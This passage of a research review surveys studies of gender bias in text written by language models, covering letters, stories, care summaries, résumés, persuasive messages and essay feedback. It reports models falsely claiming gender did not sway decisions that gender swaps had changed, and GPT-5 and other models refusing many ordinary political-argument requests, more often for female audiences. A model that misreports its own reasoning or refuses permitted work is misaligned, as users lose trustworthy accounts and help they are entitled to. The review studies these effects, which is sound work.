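For biographies, the human-written texts had a gap of 5.1 points. Only Mistral's gap was larger, at 5.4, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 had smaller gaps. The human-written biographies describe real people, so part of their gap may reflect actual differences between the women's and men's careers.

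Wan and Chang couldn't find a large public collection of human-written reference letters, so they instead used letters that models had written from full biographies in an earlier study by Wan and colleagues. Those letters had a gap of 2.3 points, about half the gap in letters written from one-line prompts. This fits the idea that a model relies less on stereotypes when it has more facts to work with, though the models also differed between the two sets.

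Only the professor reviews fit the claim. Students' reviews on the website RateMyProfessors had a gap of 0.9 points, compared with 3.3 to 5.8 for the models. However, the students reviewed different real professors, while the models reviewed imaginary ones who differed only in name, gender and race. Some groups were tiny, with ten reviews of women in economics. In accounting, reviews of men were more agentic by 22 points, and in fine arts, reviews of women were more agentic by ten. An average of such large differences could easily be near zero by chance.

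A fairer test would give people and models the same task. ScienceAlert's *Virtually Absent AI Models Practically Erase Female Characters From Kids Stories* reports a study that did this with prompts for stories about animals. The models, which included GPT-5.1, wrote fewer stories with female characters than people did. Claude wrote the most among the models, at only 4% of its stories. The same design would work well for testing warmth and competence, but this study measured only which characters appeared.

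In a 2026 paper in *Computers in Human Behavior Reports*, Wölfle and Schmuck studied warmth and competence in ChatGPT's ratings, stories and images. They found larger stereotypical differences in ChatGPT's output than in human content, according to the blogger Lee in *Are Bots More Biased Than Humans?*. Lee's summary gives no figures, so it is hard to say how much weight the finding deserves.

Researchers can check a model's portrayal of nurses or carpenters against employment statistics, but In-Mind's *Blaming the biased bot?* points out that no comparable statistics exist for character traits. Human writing is a flawed baseline because a model could match it perfectly and still repeat every stereotype in it.

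### Stories and characters

In texts generated for *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities*, models portrayed women as high in warmth and men as high in competence. Google's Gemini differed most from the other models. The study is one of the few to look beyond women and men, and it found that models described bisexual and nonbinary people more negatively, with a focus on hardship.

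Gemini stood out again in a study of pairs of characters. *From Individuals to Interactions* (Xu and Wang, 2025) tested six models that read images as well as text. Each of 1,440 prompts combined a picture with a scenario involving one man and one woman, such as a couple planning their future or teammates in a dispute. The model wrote a short profile of each character and then a story. Xu and Wang counted the warmth words and competence words in each profile and calculated the percentage that were warmth words.

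Five of the models, including GPT-4o, used a higher percentage of warmth words for women than for men, by roughly three to eight points. Gemini 2.0 Flash used a higher percentage for men, by three or four points. The split remained when Xu and Wang removed the images, so the images did not cause it. In the five models that used more warmth words for women, the gap was largest in close relationships such as couples, where many women's profiles contained warmth words but no competence words.

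Xu and Wang also tested same-gender pairs, using four of the models and some of the scenarios. The two characters' percentages differed by about 29 points for two women, 25 for two men and 25 for mixed pairs. So these models tend to make one character warmer than the other regardless of gender, and in a mixed pair the warmer one is somewhat more likely to be the woman.

The measure can't show whether profiles of women gained warmth words or lost competence words. Suppose a profile has three warmth words and two competence words, so 60% are about warmth. Adding a warmth word raises this to 67%, and removing a competence word instead raises it to 75%. Other results suggest that the women did not lose much. Profiles of women and men were about equally positive, all six models made the woman the main character more often, and GPT-4o and Gemini tended to give her the higher status.

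Masoudian, Escobedo and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes*, reversed the question by requesting traits and looking at which gender appeared in the story. Five models, two from OpenAI and three from the DeepSeek-R1 family, wrote 148,082 children's stories, each with zero to six required traits.

About 72% of the gendered words in GPT-4o's stories were male when the prompt didn't require a trait. The share was 61% when the prompt asked for one stereotypically feminine trait and 76% when it asked for a stereotypically masculine one. All the models followed this pattern except the smallest, which also wrote the worst stories.

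Negative masculine traits made the stories more male, but positive ones made them less male than stories with no required trait, again in every model but the smallest. Masoudian and colleagues relate this to an old finding in psychology that people see women more favourably than men overall. The result doesn't fit well with the idea that models reserve admirable masculine qualities for men. However, the method counts gendered words across the whole story, so it can't tell which character had the trait. A story about a rude queen and the caring boy who forgives her would get the same score if the two swapped personalities.

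Other studies of stories disagree. In research that In-Mind summarises, models more often gave heroines emotional or social themes, such as fear and community building, and heroes themes of intellect or competition, such as logic and fighting. But *Efforts to make AI inclusive accidentally create bizarre new gender biases* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a study in which popular models attributed stereotypically masculine behaviour to female characters too often. Developers may have caused this by trying to remove the opposite stereotype.

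### Summaries of care records

A model summarising a document has less freedom to invent, so any bias must show in which details it keeps and how it words them. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, used social workers' descriptions of 617 older people in London, whose average age was 82. Rickman used Llama 3 to make a gender-swapped version of each text, and excluded texts that would not make sense after a swap, such as those mentioning a mastectomy, and pairs whose versions differed in the number or length of their sentences.

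Four models then summarised both versions at six maximum lengths, producing 29,616 summaries. The models were Llama 3 8B and Google's Gemma 7B, both released in 2024, and two models from 2019, BART and T5, which served as benchmarks.

Llama 3 showed no significant gender difference in sentiment, themes or individual words, but Gemma showed many. Gemma's summaries of men contained about 5% more words for physical health and 8% more for mental health than its summaries of women, though the original texts were the same. The table lists some of the words that Gemma used at different rates for men and women.

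| Word | Summaries of women | Summaries of men |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled | 1 | 18 |
| Unable | 276 | 373 |
| Complex | 105 | 167 |
| Happy | 272 | 387 |
| Despite | 753 | 478 |
| Text | 5,042 | 2,726 |

"Text" is on the list because Gemma often opened a woman's summary by describing the document ("The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs") and a man's by describing the person. Paired summaries show the detail lost from the women's versions. One man's summary listed "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while the summary of an identical record for a woman referred to "subsequent health complications". Another man was described as living alone with a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility, while the summary for his female counterpart read, "Despite her limitations, she is independent and able to maintain her personal care."

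Rickman searched all the summaries for 54 medical terms to check whether Gemma was making up illnesses for men. The search found only 18 invented diagnoses, 11 of them for women, so the differences came mainly from Gemma leaving out information about women.

These summaries present women as more capable than men, which reverses the usual stereotype but could still harm women. Councils allocate care according to need, so a woman who seems to be coping may wait longer or get less help. Rickman did not test whether care workers would decide differently after reading the summaries.

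In Wan and Chang's test, where Llama 3 had to make up nearly everything, it wrote less agentic letters and biographies for women than for men, but the same size of model summarised real records even-handedly. That result may not extend to all summaries, because Rickman notes that another study found more gender bias in Llama 3 when it summarised material from Wikipedia.

### Anger, sadness and pride

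Emotion is distinct from warmth, but it affects how competent someone seems. In *Angry Men, Sad Women*, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2024) gave models a male or female persona and an event, and recorded which emotion the models attributed to the persona. The models, which included Llama 2, are now old.

| Emotion | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Sadness | 10,635 | 6,886 |
| Fear | 12,589 | 10,604 |
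| Joy | 6,520 | 4,415 |
| Frustration | 5,990 | 9,419 |
| Pride | 1,392 | 3,275 |

The models also linked men with anger. One version of Llama 2 attributed pride to men more than seven times as often as to women. Pride is the most relevant emotion to whether models describe men as capable, because people usually feel proud of something they have achieved.

This task exaggerates stereotypes, because the model is told almost nothing besides the event and the persona's gender. The stories that Xu and Wang collected from newer models had a plot and characters with names and roles. Five of the six models still attached more emotion words to the woman, though for GPT-4o the difference was only one or two words per story. Gemini, the sixth, attached more to the man.

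### Warmth or competence?

There is stronger evidence that models describe women as warmer than that they describe them as less competent. Much of the research can't separate the two, because in both Wan and Chang's classifier and Xu and Wang's percentages, one goes down whenever the other goes up. These studies therefore support only the claim that, in most of the tested models, warmth makes up a larger share of descriptions of women than of men.

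The claim that models describe women as less competent depends heavily on measures of agentic language, which mix ability with assertiveness. The ratio of 1.08 from ChatGPT's 120 letters and the competence scores in *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities* support the claim for ability itself, but GPT-4o and Gemini wrote stories with high-status women, and Gemma's summaries portrayed women as coping well. None of these models is among the strongest of December 2026, and a newer one could describe women as more or less competent than these do.

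## Whom do models present as an authority, and how confidently?

Most of the lawyers in models' stories about working people are women. But the résumés ChatGPT writes make women younger and less experienced than men, and the talking bears that models invent are almost never female. Very little research has measured whether models write about women and men with different degrees of confidence.

### Jobs in stories

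Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, asked ten models to write the opening of a story about a character with a particular job. They collected 75 stories from each model for each of 106 jobs. They asked for the character's full name but didn't mention gender, so they used a program to infer gender from the name. The program's labels matched human labels for almost 99% of a sample of 3,000 stories.

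Women were the main characters in roughly 65% to 80% of a typical model's stories. In 35 of the jobs, at least 80% of the characters were women, while only five jobs were as heavily male. Most of the characters were women even in jobs that people see as neutral or slightly male, such as lawyer. All ten models, which include GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are now much less capable than the strongest ones.

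Chen and colleagues then ranked the jobs by their share of male characters and compared this ranking with US employment statistics and with ratings, published in 2003, of how male or female people think each job is. The models' ranking resembled both but was closer to the ratings. So although the share of female characters rose in nearly every job, the jobs that people consider most male stayed near the male end of the list. The invented figures below show how both can happen at once.

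| Job (all figures invented) | Women in the real job | Women people expect | Women in the stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carpenter | 5% | 10% | 40% |
| Accountant | 60% | 35% | 75% |
| Lawyer | 40% | 45% | 85% |
| Nurse | 88% | 90% | 98% |

In every row, the share of women is higher in the stories than in the workforce or in people's expectations. But the four jobs still follow the order people expect, with accountants more often male than lawyers, although in this invented workforce lawyers are more often male.

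Chen and colleagues used Kendall's tau to measure how well two rankings agree. Tau is the number of job pairs that the rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings score 1, and unrelated ones score about 0. In the invented table, the stories agree with the real workforce on five of the six pairs, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. They agree with people's expectations on all six, so tau is 1.

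The real gaps were much smaller. GPT-4o scored 0.54 against the employment statistics and 0.57 against the ratings, so it put about 77% of pairs of jobs in the same order as the statistics and 78% in the same order as the ratings. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the largest gap, with 0.34 and 0.46. All ten models scored higher against the ratings, but part of the reason may be that the employment statistics are coarser. They have one figure for "writers and authors", while the ratings treat writers and authors separately, and ties like this can lower the score. The evidence that models keep the familiar order of jobs is stronger than the evidence that they prefer stereotypes to facts.

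Chen and colleagues suspect that post-training caused the surplus of women, because men were the main characters in 82% of the stories by GPT-2 XL, an early model that had no post-training. The comparison is suggestive, but GPT-2 XL is several years older than the other models, so other changes in how developers build models could also explain the difference.

A senior job doesn't guarantee a character much authority in the story, either. *Neutrality Bites* (Finkley, Li and Walsh, 2026) summarises research by Lucy and Bamman, who found that GPT-3's stories described female characters mainly by their appearance and linked male characters with power. Counting job titles alone would have missed this difference. GPT-3 dates from 2020, so the finding may not hold for later models.

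### Age and experience in résumés

People often treat someone as an authority because of their experience. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) had ChatGPT write résumés for imaginary applicants and then evaluate those résumés. According to Science News' *Biased online images train AI bots to see women as younger*, they used 54 occupations, 16 women's names and 16 men's names, and collected almost 17,300 résumés for each gender.

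Dylan Walsh of UC Berkeley reports that the women in ChatGPT's résumés were 1.6 years younger than the men and had less work experience. Guilbeault and colleagues found no systematic age difference between women and men in US census data on the workforce, so ChatGPT wasn't reproducing a real age gap.

ChatGPT also gave the women's résumés lower scores on a scale from 1 to 100. Stanford University (2025) notes that ChatGPT rated older men higher even when it had started from the same information. The bias could lie entirely in how ChatGPT wrote the résumés, not in how it scored them, if it gave women shorter careers and then marked them down for lack of experience. To test the scoring separately, researchers would have to submit the same finished résumé under both a woman's name and a man's.

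A real applicant would correct an invented employment history, so the 1.6 years matter less than they might seem. But she may be less likely to notice that the draft makes her achievements sound like a junior employee's.

The same age gap appears across much of the internet. Guilbeault and colleagues found that female celebrities on the film database IMDb were on average 6.5 years younger in their pictures than male ones. In image searches for occupations, men were more likely to look older than women in higher-status jobs, but the correlation was weak, at about 0.1.

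### Choosing between a woman and a man

A model can make the lawyer in a story a woman without turning anyone down, but choosing between job candidates means rejecting some of them. Chen and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Nghiem and colleagues had models pick the "best" candidate from lists of names for 40 occupations. The models significantly favoured the names of white men. Being male was not always an advantage, however. Chen and colleagues also report that An and colleagues found discrimination against Hispanic applicants, particularly men, in models' hiring decisions.

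Models can also choose between people's judgements. *Do Gender Cues Affect LLM Value Trade-offs?* (2026) tested seven models on dilemmas in which a woman and a man supported different courses of action. For example, Maria might want to delay a product launch for safety checks, while Tom wants to keep the date he promised to customers. The researchers would ask a model whom it supports, then swap Maria's and Tom's roles and ask again. A model unaffected by gender would support the same course of action both times.

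All seven models sometimes changed their decision after a swap, and the paper suggests that small cues can matter more when the competing values are close in importance. When the decision changed, every model sided with the woman more often than with the man. In the example, that would mean backing Maria both when she wanted the delay and when she wanted to keep the date. This is deference towards women, but only in the dilemmas where gender changed the decision. In the others, the model supported the same action whoever proposed it.

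The models also had to report whether gender had influenced them. They often reported no influence, even when swapping the genders had changed their decision. Users therefore can't rely on a chatbot's answer when they ask whether it is taking sides by gender.

### The default character

The animal-story experiment mentioned earlier tested how models fill in a character's gender when the prompt leaves it open, using characters with no job and no human body. Finkley and colleagues at the University of Washington gave six models the start of a story in which an animal says it must go somewhere, and asked for up to three sentences about what happened when it got there.

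The researchers combined seven animals (bear, bird, cat, dog, mouse, pig and rabbit) with four destinations (farm, kitchen, river and store) and ran each combination 50 times at two or three temperatures, which produced 23,800 stories. They used a program to find the pronouns that referred to the animal and checked its output against 200 stories they had labeled by hand. A story counted as neutral if it called the animal "it" or "they", or only repeated a phrase such as "the pig".

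For comparison, the table includes responses from 1,327 people who completed almost the same story in an earlier survey by *The Pudding*, a data journalism site. The last column gives the share of gendered characters who were female.

| Writer | Neutral | Male | Female | Female share of gendered characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 22% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 1% |
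| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 3% |
| All six models | 57.2% | 40.6% | 2.2% | 5% |
| People | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% | 25% |

More than half of the few female characters were cats. The dog was female in only 19 of its 3,400 stories, and the bear in only eight of 3,400. Neither the sampling temperature nor the setting, such as a kitchen, made much difference to how often the animal was female.

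Finkley and colleagues calculate that models were a sixth as likely as people to write a female character. But the people were all asked about a river, while the models' average covers all four settings. In the river stories, 2.8% of the models' characters were female and 31.6% were male. The models therefore wrote about a fifth fewer male characters than people did, and about four-fifths fewer female ones. This gap is slightly smaller than the published one but still very large. The people were also readers of one website who chose to take part, so they may not be typical.

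Finkley and colleagues mainly argue that gender neutrality makes bias worse, because it erases female characters while male ones remain. They speculate that developers encourage models to avoid gender as a safeguard against bias, and would prefer models to distribute genders more evenly. The figures for individual models only partly support this argument. OLMo was the most neutral of the six models, but its gendered characters were female almost as often as those written by people. GPT-5.1 was the least neutral and had hardly any female characters. People also wrote neutrally about birds 64% of the time, so "it" is not always a sign of caution.

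Models may well have learned this habit from children's stories written by people. Walsh had earlier examined 300 popular children's books, and University of Washington (2026) reports that of the 13 most common kinds of animal in them, most were usually male. Cats, ducks and birds were slightly more often female.

GPT-4o was tested in both this experiment and the one on jobs. Most of the workers it wrote about were women, but it made about 14 animals male for every one it made female. Finkley and colleagues had expected developers to have adjusted their models for stories about human occupations, which have received a lot of attention, but to have overlooked talking animals. GPT-4o's results fit that explanation, although neither study shows what its developers did. Whatever the cause, a model that passes a test on doctors and nurses may still default to male characters elsewhere.

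Models' default gender for human characters without a stated job is less clear. In *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), ChatGPT described 40 characters whose gender the prompts apparently didn't specify. It used "she" for 22, "he" for 15 and no pronoun for three. A split of 22 to 15 could easily occur by chance.

### Abstract words and men

A male default may extend to words that have nothing to do with people. *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (Guilbeault and Desikan, 2026) examined about 103,000 English words and phrases that people had rated from 1 (abstract, such as "justice") to 5 (concrete, such as "rock").

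Guilbeault and Desikan gave each term a gender score based on its embedding, the long list of numbers that a language model uses to represent a word. Words that people use in similar ways have similar embeddings. The researchers took five pairs of words, such as "man" and "woman" or "he" and "she", subtracted the female embedding from the male one in each pair, and averaged the results to get a direction that runs from female to male. A term's gender score is the cosine of the angle between its embedding and that direction, so a positive score means that the term lies closer to the male words. The researchers repeated the procedure in 12 models, ranging from simple word embeddings to a recent model from OpenAI.

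More masculine terms were more abstract in all 12. The average correlation was weak (−0.17), with gender scores accounting for about 3% of the variation in concreteness. The most feminine tenth of terms had an average concreteness rating of 3.42, and the most masculine tenth 2.83. The correlation was weaker for single words (−0.09) than for phrases (−0.25). Among communication words, "crying", "singing" and "whisper" were at the feminine, concrete end, while "justify", "condone" and "vindicate" were at the masculine, abstract end.

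Because an embedding doesn't show what a model will write, Guilbeault and Desikan also used an existing collection of free associations, in which people and three models had given their first three responses to each of more than 10,000 cue words. Abstract cues tended to produce more masculine words than concrete ones, about as strongly in the models as in people. The average correlation between a cue's concreteness and the gender score of the responses was −0.22 for Llama 3, −0.18 for Claude 3.5 Haiku and −0.14 for Mistral, compared with −0.18 for people. One of the 12 methods of scoring gender gave a small result in the opposite direction for all three models.

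This is relevant to authority because the abstract words include many that people use to argue and judge. Guilbeault and Desikan cite a study of more than half a million LinkedIn recommendations, in which people tended to recommend men in abstract terms and women in concrete ones. Their own paper didn't test whether models do the same in letters or biographies. If models do, it might not put women at a disadvantage, because many employers would find a concrete statement like "She cut waiting times from nine weeks to four" more impressive than an abstract one like "He is a strategic thinker".

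### Certainty about a person

Hedging a claim about someone is different from describing that person as unsure. "Priya is probably our best analyst" hedges the writer's claim but doesn't make Priya seem timid. "Priya never presents a figure until a colleague has checked it" is a firm statement, but some readers will conclude that she lacks confidence. Counting hedges would pick up only the first sentence.

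The first kind of uncertainty can hurt a candidate in a reference letter. Employers expect glowing references, so a single phrase that weakens the recommendation can outweigh a paragraph of compliments. In their 2003 study of letters for medical faculty, Trix and Psenka called such phrases "doubt raisers" and found them more often in letters for women. They can be hedges ("she appears to be reliable"), faint praise ("she meets the requirements of the post") or unexplained hints of trouble ("she has had a difficult year").

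None of the large studies of model-written letters described earlier counted doubt raisers. A letter that calls a woman "brilliant" and then adds that she "should do well with the right support" could still score highly on their measures. Researchers could easily count doubt raisers by searching letters like those the studies collected.

There is very little direct evidence on whether models express different levels of certainty about women and men. The two most relevant studies date from 2024 and used models that are now old. Neither study had a model write about matched women and men and then compared the hedging in the texts.

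### Probability words

In *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024) studied how models interpret 17 expressions of likelihood, such as "almost certain", "probably" and "little chance". They inserted each expression into ten sentences about everyday habits, once with "she" and once with "he". A model might be given "She probably takes the bus to work" and asked for the probability, from 0 to 1, that she does.

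The person's gender made almost no difference. Tang and colleagues mention only one exception, GPT-4's interpretation of "probably", and the median answer there was the same for women and men. The p-value was 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05. With 17 expressions and several models, chance could easily produce one result like that.

Ten sentences per gender are too few to rule out small differences, and sentences about taking the bus hardly test stereotypes about ability. More importantly, the experiment tested how models interpret probability words, not how often they use them. A model could interpret "probably" the same way regardless of gender and still use it more often when praising women.

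### Scientific abstracts

Pervez and Titus (2024), in *Inclusivity in Large Language Models*, came closer to measuring certainty in model writing. They had Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Mistral Large rewrite 3,390 scientific abstracts. A program then counted words in categories such as certainty and tentativeness. The researchers compared the 418 abstracts written only by women with the 946 written only by men, inferring gender from the authors' names.

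The t-statistics in the table, one for each of four word categories, can be read like the z-scores described earlier. A positive number means the words were more common in men's abstracts, and values above about 1.96 or below about −1.96 are significant.

| Type of word | Original abstracts | Claude | Gemini | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | −0.01 | −0.54 | −1.66 | −1.90 |
| Tentative | −0.31 | 0.23 | 1.67 | 0.86 |
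| Achievement | −0.78 | −3.22 | −2.15 | −2.67 |
| Curiosity | 1.06 | 3.75 | 2.60 | 2.66 |

None of the gaps in certain or tentative words was significant, either before or after rewriting. The rewritten abstracts by women had slightly more certain words, which is the reverse of the stereotype. The largest gap, Mistral's, was only about 0.11 of a standard deviation.

Rewriting did leave women's abstracts with more achievement words than men's, and men's with more curiosity words, although neither gap was significant in the originals. Pervez and Titus conclude that models magnify differences between women's and men's writing. But they greatly overstate the differences by misreading the t-statistics. For example, they write that women used 5.86 times more words than men, but 5.86 is a t-statistic, which with this many abstracts corresponds to a gap of about a third of a standard deviation.

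The models received only the text of each abstract, without the authors' names, so they could have reacted to gender only through clues in the writing. Women and men may also have written about different subjects. If models add more words about curiosity when they rewrite papers in one field, and more men work in that field, the same gap would appear without any gender bias. The study is some evidence that rewriting doesn't make women's science sound less certain, but it can't show what happens when a model is given the author's name.

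### Risk and assigned gender

Willingness to take risks is another part of seeming confident, and here models do draw on a gender stereotype. In *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2025), two models classified people as risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse investors from short descriptions. Both tended to call men risk-loving and women risk-averse. The paper notes that this matches research finding that women are more cautious on average. But an average is weak evidence about any one investor, and the models had no option to answer that they couldn't tell.

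A model may also have to act as a woman or a man rather than describe one. *Can Risk-taking AI-Assistants suitably represent entities* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) examined how closely models reproduce human attitudes to risk, including differences between women and men, and how easily the models' attitudes can be shifted. DeepSeek Reasoner and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite partly matched human behaviour, with notable discrepancies. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) had two models play economic games under neutral and gendered prompts and found subtle differences.

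Mazyaki and colleagues consider this adaptation useful because it lets an assistant represent an individual's preferences more accurately. That is a good argument when the person has described their own attitude to risk. It is much weaker when the assistant knows only their gender, because a woman who is happy to invest in shares could end up with an assistant that bargains or invests too cautiously for her.

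However, these experiments provide little evidence of how confidently models write. A model playing a cautious investor may turn down every gamble and still explain, without expressing any doubt, why bonds are the better choice.

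## Does a model's tone change when it is told the reader's gender?

Most models that researchers have tested write more warmly when the prompt describes the reader as a woman, and more directly when it describes the reader as a man. The difference is clearest in persuasive messages. It is much smaller in feedback on school essays, where some models show no sign of it.

Researchers usually test this with a stated cue, meaning that the prompt gives the person's gender outright, as in "my female coworker".

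### Persuasive messages and arguments

For *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text*, Pauli, Barrett and colleagues (2026) used 300 requests, half for a personal message, such as asking a coworker to swap lunch shifts, and half for a political argument, such as the case for lowering the voting age to 16. They made a female and a male version of each request by describing the recipient as female or male, or by asking for an argument "targeting" a female or male audience. Thirteen models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and several versions of Llama and Qwen, then wrote two or three sentences for each version. None of the thirteen is among the strongest models of December 2026.

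In one pair, Llama 3.3 wrote messages to persuade the user's sibling to learn a language with them. The message to a brother opened with "Hey bro" and said it would be a game-changer for their careers. The message to a sister mentioned looking forward to quality time together.

Pauli and colleagues scored the texts in 19 categories. They include appeals to logic, emotion and credibility, six persuasion principles from the psychologist Robert Cialdini (such as returning a favour), and agentic and communal language. The rest are three kinds of goal (getting something done, building a relationship, protecting someone's self-image) and five tones (direct, polite, formal, playful and affectionate).

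To see how the scoring works, suppose a model writes these two messages:

- To a woman (invented): "You're always so kind about these things! Could you possibly swap lunch shifts with me on Friday?"
- To a man (invented): "Can you swap lunch shifts with me on Friday? I'll take yours on Monday."

A model judge, GPT-4o, compares the two messages on a scale from −3 to 3, where a positive score means the message it reads first has more of the quality. It then compares them again in the opposite order. Pauli and colleagues subtract the second score from the first and halve the result, so a positive final score means the woman's message has more of the quality.

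| Category (all scores invented) | Woman's message first | Man's message first | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affectionate | 2 | −1 | 1.5 |
| Direct | −2 | 2 | −2 |
| Formal | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The scores for "formal" cancel out because the judge favoured whichever message came first. The judge also had instructions to avoid zero where possible, even for minor differences, so single scores are less trustworthy, but arbitrary choices should largely cancel out in the average over 150 pairs.

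The averages followed a similar pattern in all 13 models. Texts for women were more affectionate, polite and communal, and they relied more on emotion, friendliness and the relationship. Texts for men were more direct and agentic, and they relied more on facts and practical benefits. The judge's definition of "polite" included deferential and hedged wording, so in that sense the texts for women were also more deferential.

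In the political arguments, the reasons changed as well as the tone. Llama 3.3's case against a carbon tax cited the cost of groceries and the burden on single mothers when written for women, and job losses in male-dominated industries when written for men. Across its arguments, "family" appeared 62 times for women and 32 times for men, while "innovation" appeared twice for women and 27 times for men.

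The prompts encouraged some of this tailoring. They told the model it was a rhetorician "who knows how to persuade different target groups", and asking for an argument aimed at women is close to asking for a different argument. Even "my female coworker" suggests that her gender matters, since most people would just write "my coworker". The study is good evidence of what models do when a prompt draws attention to the reader's gender, but weaker evidence of what they do when gender comes up in passing, as in "Ask Anna if she can swap shifts."

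### Differences between models

To compare models, Pauli and colleagues added up the sizes of the 19 average differences, ignoring their direction. For messages, GPT-5 had a significantly larger total than the older GPT-4.1, so a newer model does not necessarily treat women and men more alike. Models that wrote longer texts did not have significantly larger totals.

The total is hard to interpret by itself because it leaves out the direction of each difference, so chance differences don't cancel out. If final scores typically varied by one point from pair to pair, a model whose tone did not depend on the reader's gender would still have a total of about 1.2 (19 × 0.8/√150). Some categories also overlap, so a single friendly phrase can raise the scores for affectionate, communal and relational language at once.

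All the models wrote the messages, but three refused so many of the political arguments that Pauli and colleagues left them out of that comparison. The other ten refused 1.3% of them or less.

| Model | Refusals, female audience | Refusals, male audience |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84.7% | 69.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 64.0% | 53.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 46.0% | 40.0% |

GPT-5 refused 127 of the 150 requests for a female audience and 104 of those for a male one, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. A campaigner trying to reach women would therefore have got less help from GPT-5 than one trying to reach men. The gaps for the other two models are less certain. Perhaps GPT-5's training made it more cautious about stereotyping or manipulating women, but Pauli and colleagues did not investigate the cause.

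### Checking the judge

Pauli and colleagues tested their judge in several ways, using only the texts by Llama 3.3. They first repeated the scoring with Qwen2.5 72B in place of GPT-4o. The two judges' average differences across the 19 categories had a rank correlation of 0.85 for messages and 0.81 for arguments, so the pattern is unlikely to be a quirk of GPT-4o. But a rank correlation compares only the order of the categories, so it could be perfect even if one judge's gaps were twice as large as the other's. Two models trained on similar text may also share stereotypes.

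They then replaced gendered words such as "woman" with neutral ones and scored the texts again. The new results correlated with the old ones at 0.99 for both messages and arguments. This is weak evidence for messages, because only 11% of those to women and 13% of those to men contained gendered words, so most of the texts stayed the same. The arguments were a much better test, since 98% of those for women and 73% of those for men did. The judge was evidently not just reacting to gendered words, but it could still have recognised the audience from topics such as reproductive rights.

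People noticed the pattern too. Seven volunteers compared the messages and 11 paid workers compared the arguments. They chose which text seemed warmer or more emotional and which seemed more practical or direct, rather than scoring all 19 categories. They picked the women's texts as warmer and the men's as more practical significantly more often than the reverse. But they often disagreed about individual pairs, with agreement as low as 0.09, barely better than chance. A recipient might well see nothing unusual in any one message. The raters weren't asked about politeness, so the evidence for that part of the result comes only from the model judges.

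### Other languages

GPT-5 mini also wrote messages in 15 languages besides English, including Danish, Japanese, Turkish and Khmer. The differences between women's and men's messages generally went in the same direction in every language. The gap in Chinese was significantly larger than in any other language except English.

Pauli and colleagues matched each of the 15 languages to a country and found no correlation between the size of the gap and the country's score on the United Nations' Gender Inequality Index. With so few countries, a correlation would have to reach about 0.5 to be significant. The prompts were also all in English, and only the reply language changed. This avoided translation differences between prompts, but it may have led the model to draw on the same associations each time. The experiment therefore can't show whether a society's inequality affects what models learn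 from its language.

The judge was less reliable in some languages. When Pauli and colleagues translated the messages into English and scored them again, the gap usually changed by 14% or less, but for Vietnamese it changed by about half. They tested no other model in these languages, so the results may not hold for other developers' models.

### Feedback on school essays

A teacher commenting on identical essays has less reason to treat girls and boys differently than someone trying to persuade them does. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) gave 600 essays by eighth-grade students, usually aged 13 or 14, to four models that are now old (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B). Half the essays were letters to a principal about compulsory community service, and half argued that a face-like shape on Mars was a natural landform. Each model played an English teacher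 and commented on every essay with "The student is female" in the prompt, with "The student is male", and with no label.

Tan and colleagues used the log-odds method described earlier to find the words that best distinguished the two sets of feedback. They kept words that were significant for more than one model and removed those that reflected only the essay topics.

| Kind of word | More common in feedback to girls | More common in feedback to boys |
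|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | I, we, you, our | none |
| Praise and feeling | love, wonderful, appreciate, feel, empathy, relatable | good, interesting |
| Suggestions | may, consider, instead | try |
| Argument and evidence | opinion, importance | claim, statement, data, detail, example, point, article, support, explain, why, specific, providing, contradict |
| Other | individual, mindful, respectful, responsibility, tone | audience, prompt, proofread, informal |

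Girls got more personal and affectionate comments, such as "I love your confidence in expressing your opinion!", while boys got more requests for evidence and explanation. GPT-3.5 also wrote about how volunteering could benefit "girls like us", as if it were a girl.

In a study by Tan and colleagues, stating a student's gender changed the wording of model-written feedback only slightly. With no gender label, the 20 words typical of feedback to girls made up 6.1% of the words counted. Their share rose to about 6.7% when the prompt described the student as female and fell to 5.7% when it described the student as male. This gap of about one percentage point probably overstates the effect, because the researchers chose the 20 words based on differences in the same feedback. Describing a student as unmotivated had a much larger effect, raising the share of words typical of that label from 5.8%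 to about 10.1%.

The word lists also depended on the assignment. Only 24% to 38% of the top words for race and gender labels were the same for both essay topics, although some of the others were close in meaning. "Empathy" and "responsibility" fit comments on an essay about community service better than comments on one about a rock formation.

Names alone had smaller and less consistent effects than labels. Eloundou and colleagues had likewise found only tiny differences in ChatGPT's tone. For requests for information about technology, they linked a warmer, more conversational tone to female-sounding names by just 50.9% to 49.1%. But a teacher who leaves out both the label and the name may still not get neutral feedback. *It's How You Ask* (2026) found that models also respond to writing styles associated with women and men.

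### Did girls get more choice or less?

"Consider" and "may" leave more of the decision to the student than "try" does. Tan and colleagues interpret similar words in feedback to high achievers as offering those students a choice. By that reasoning, girls received more deferential feedback than boys.

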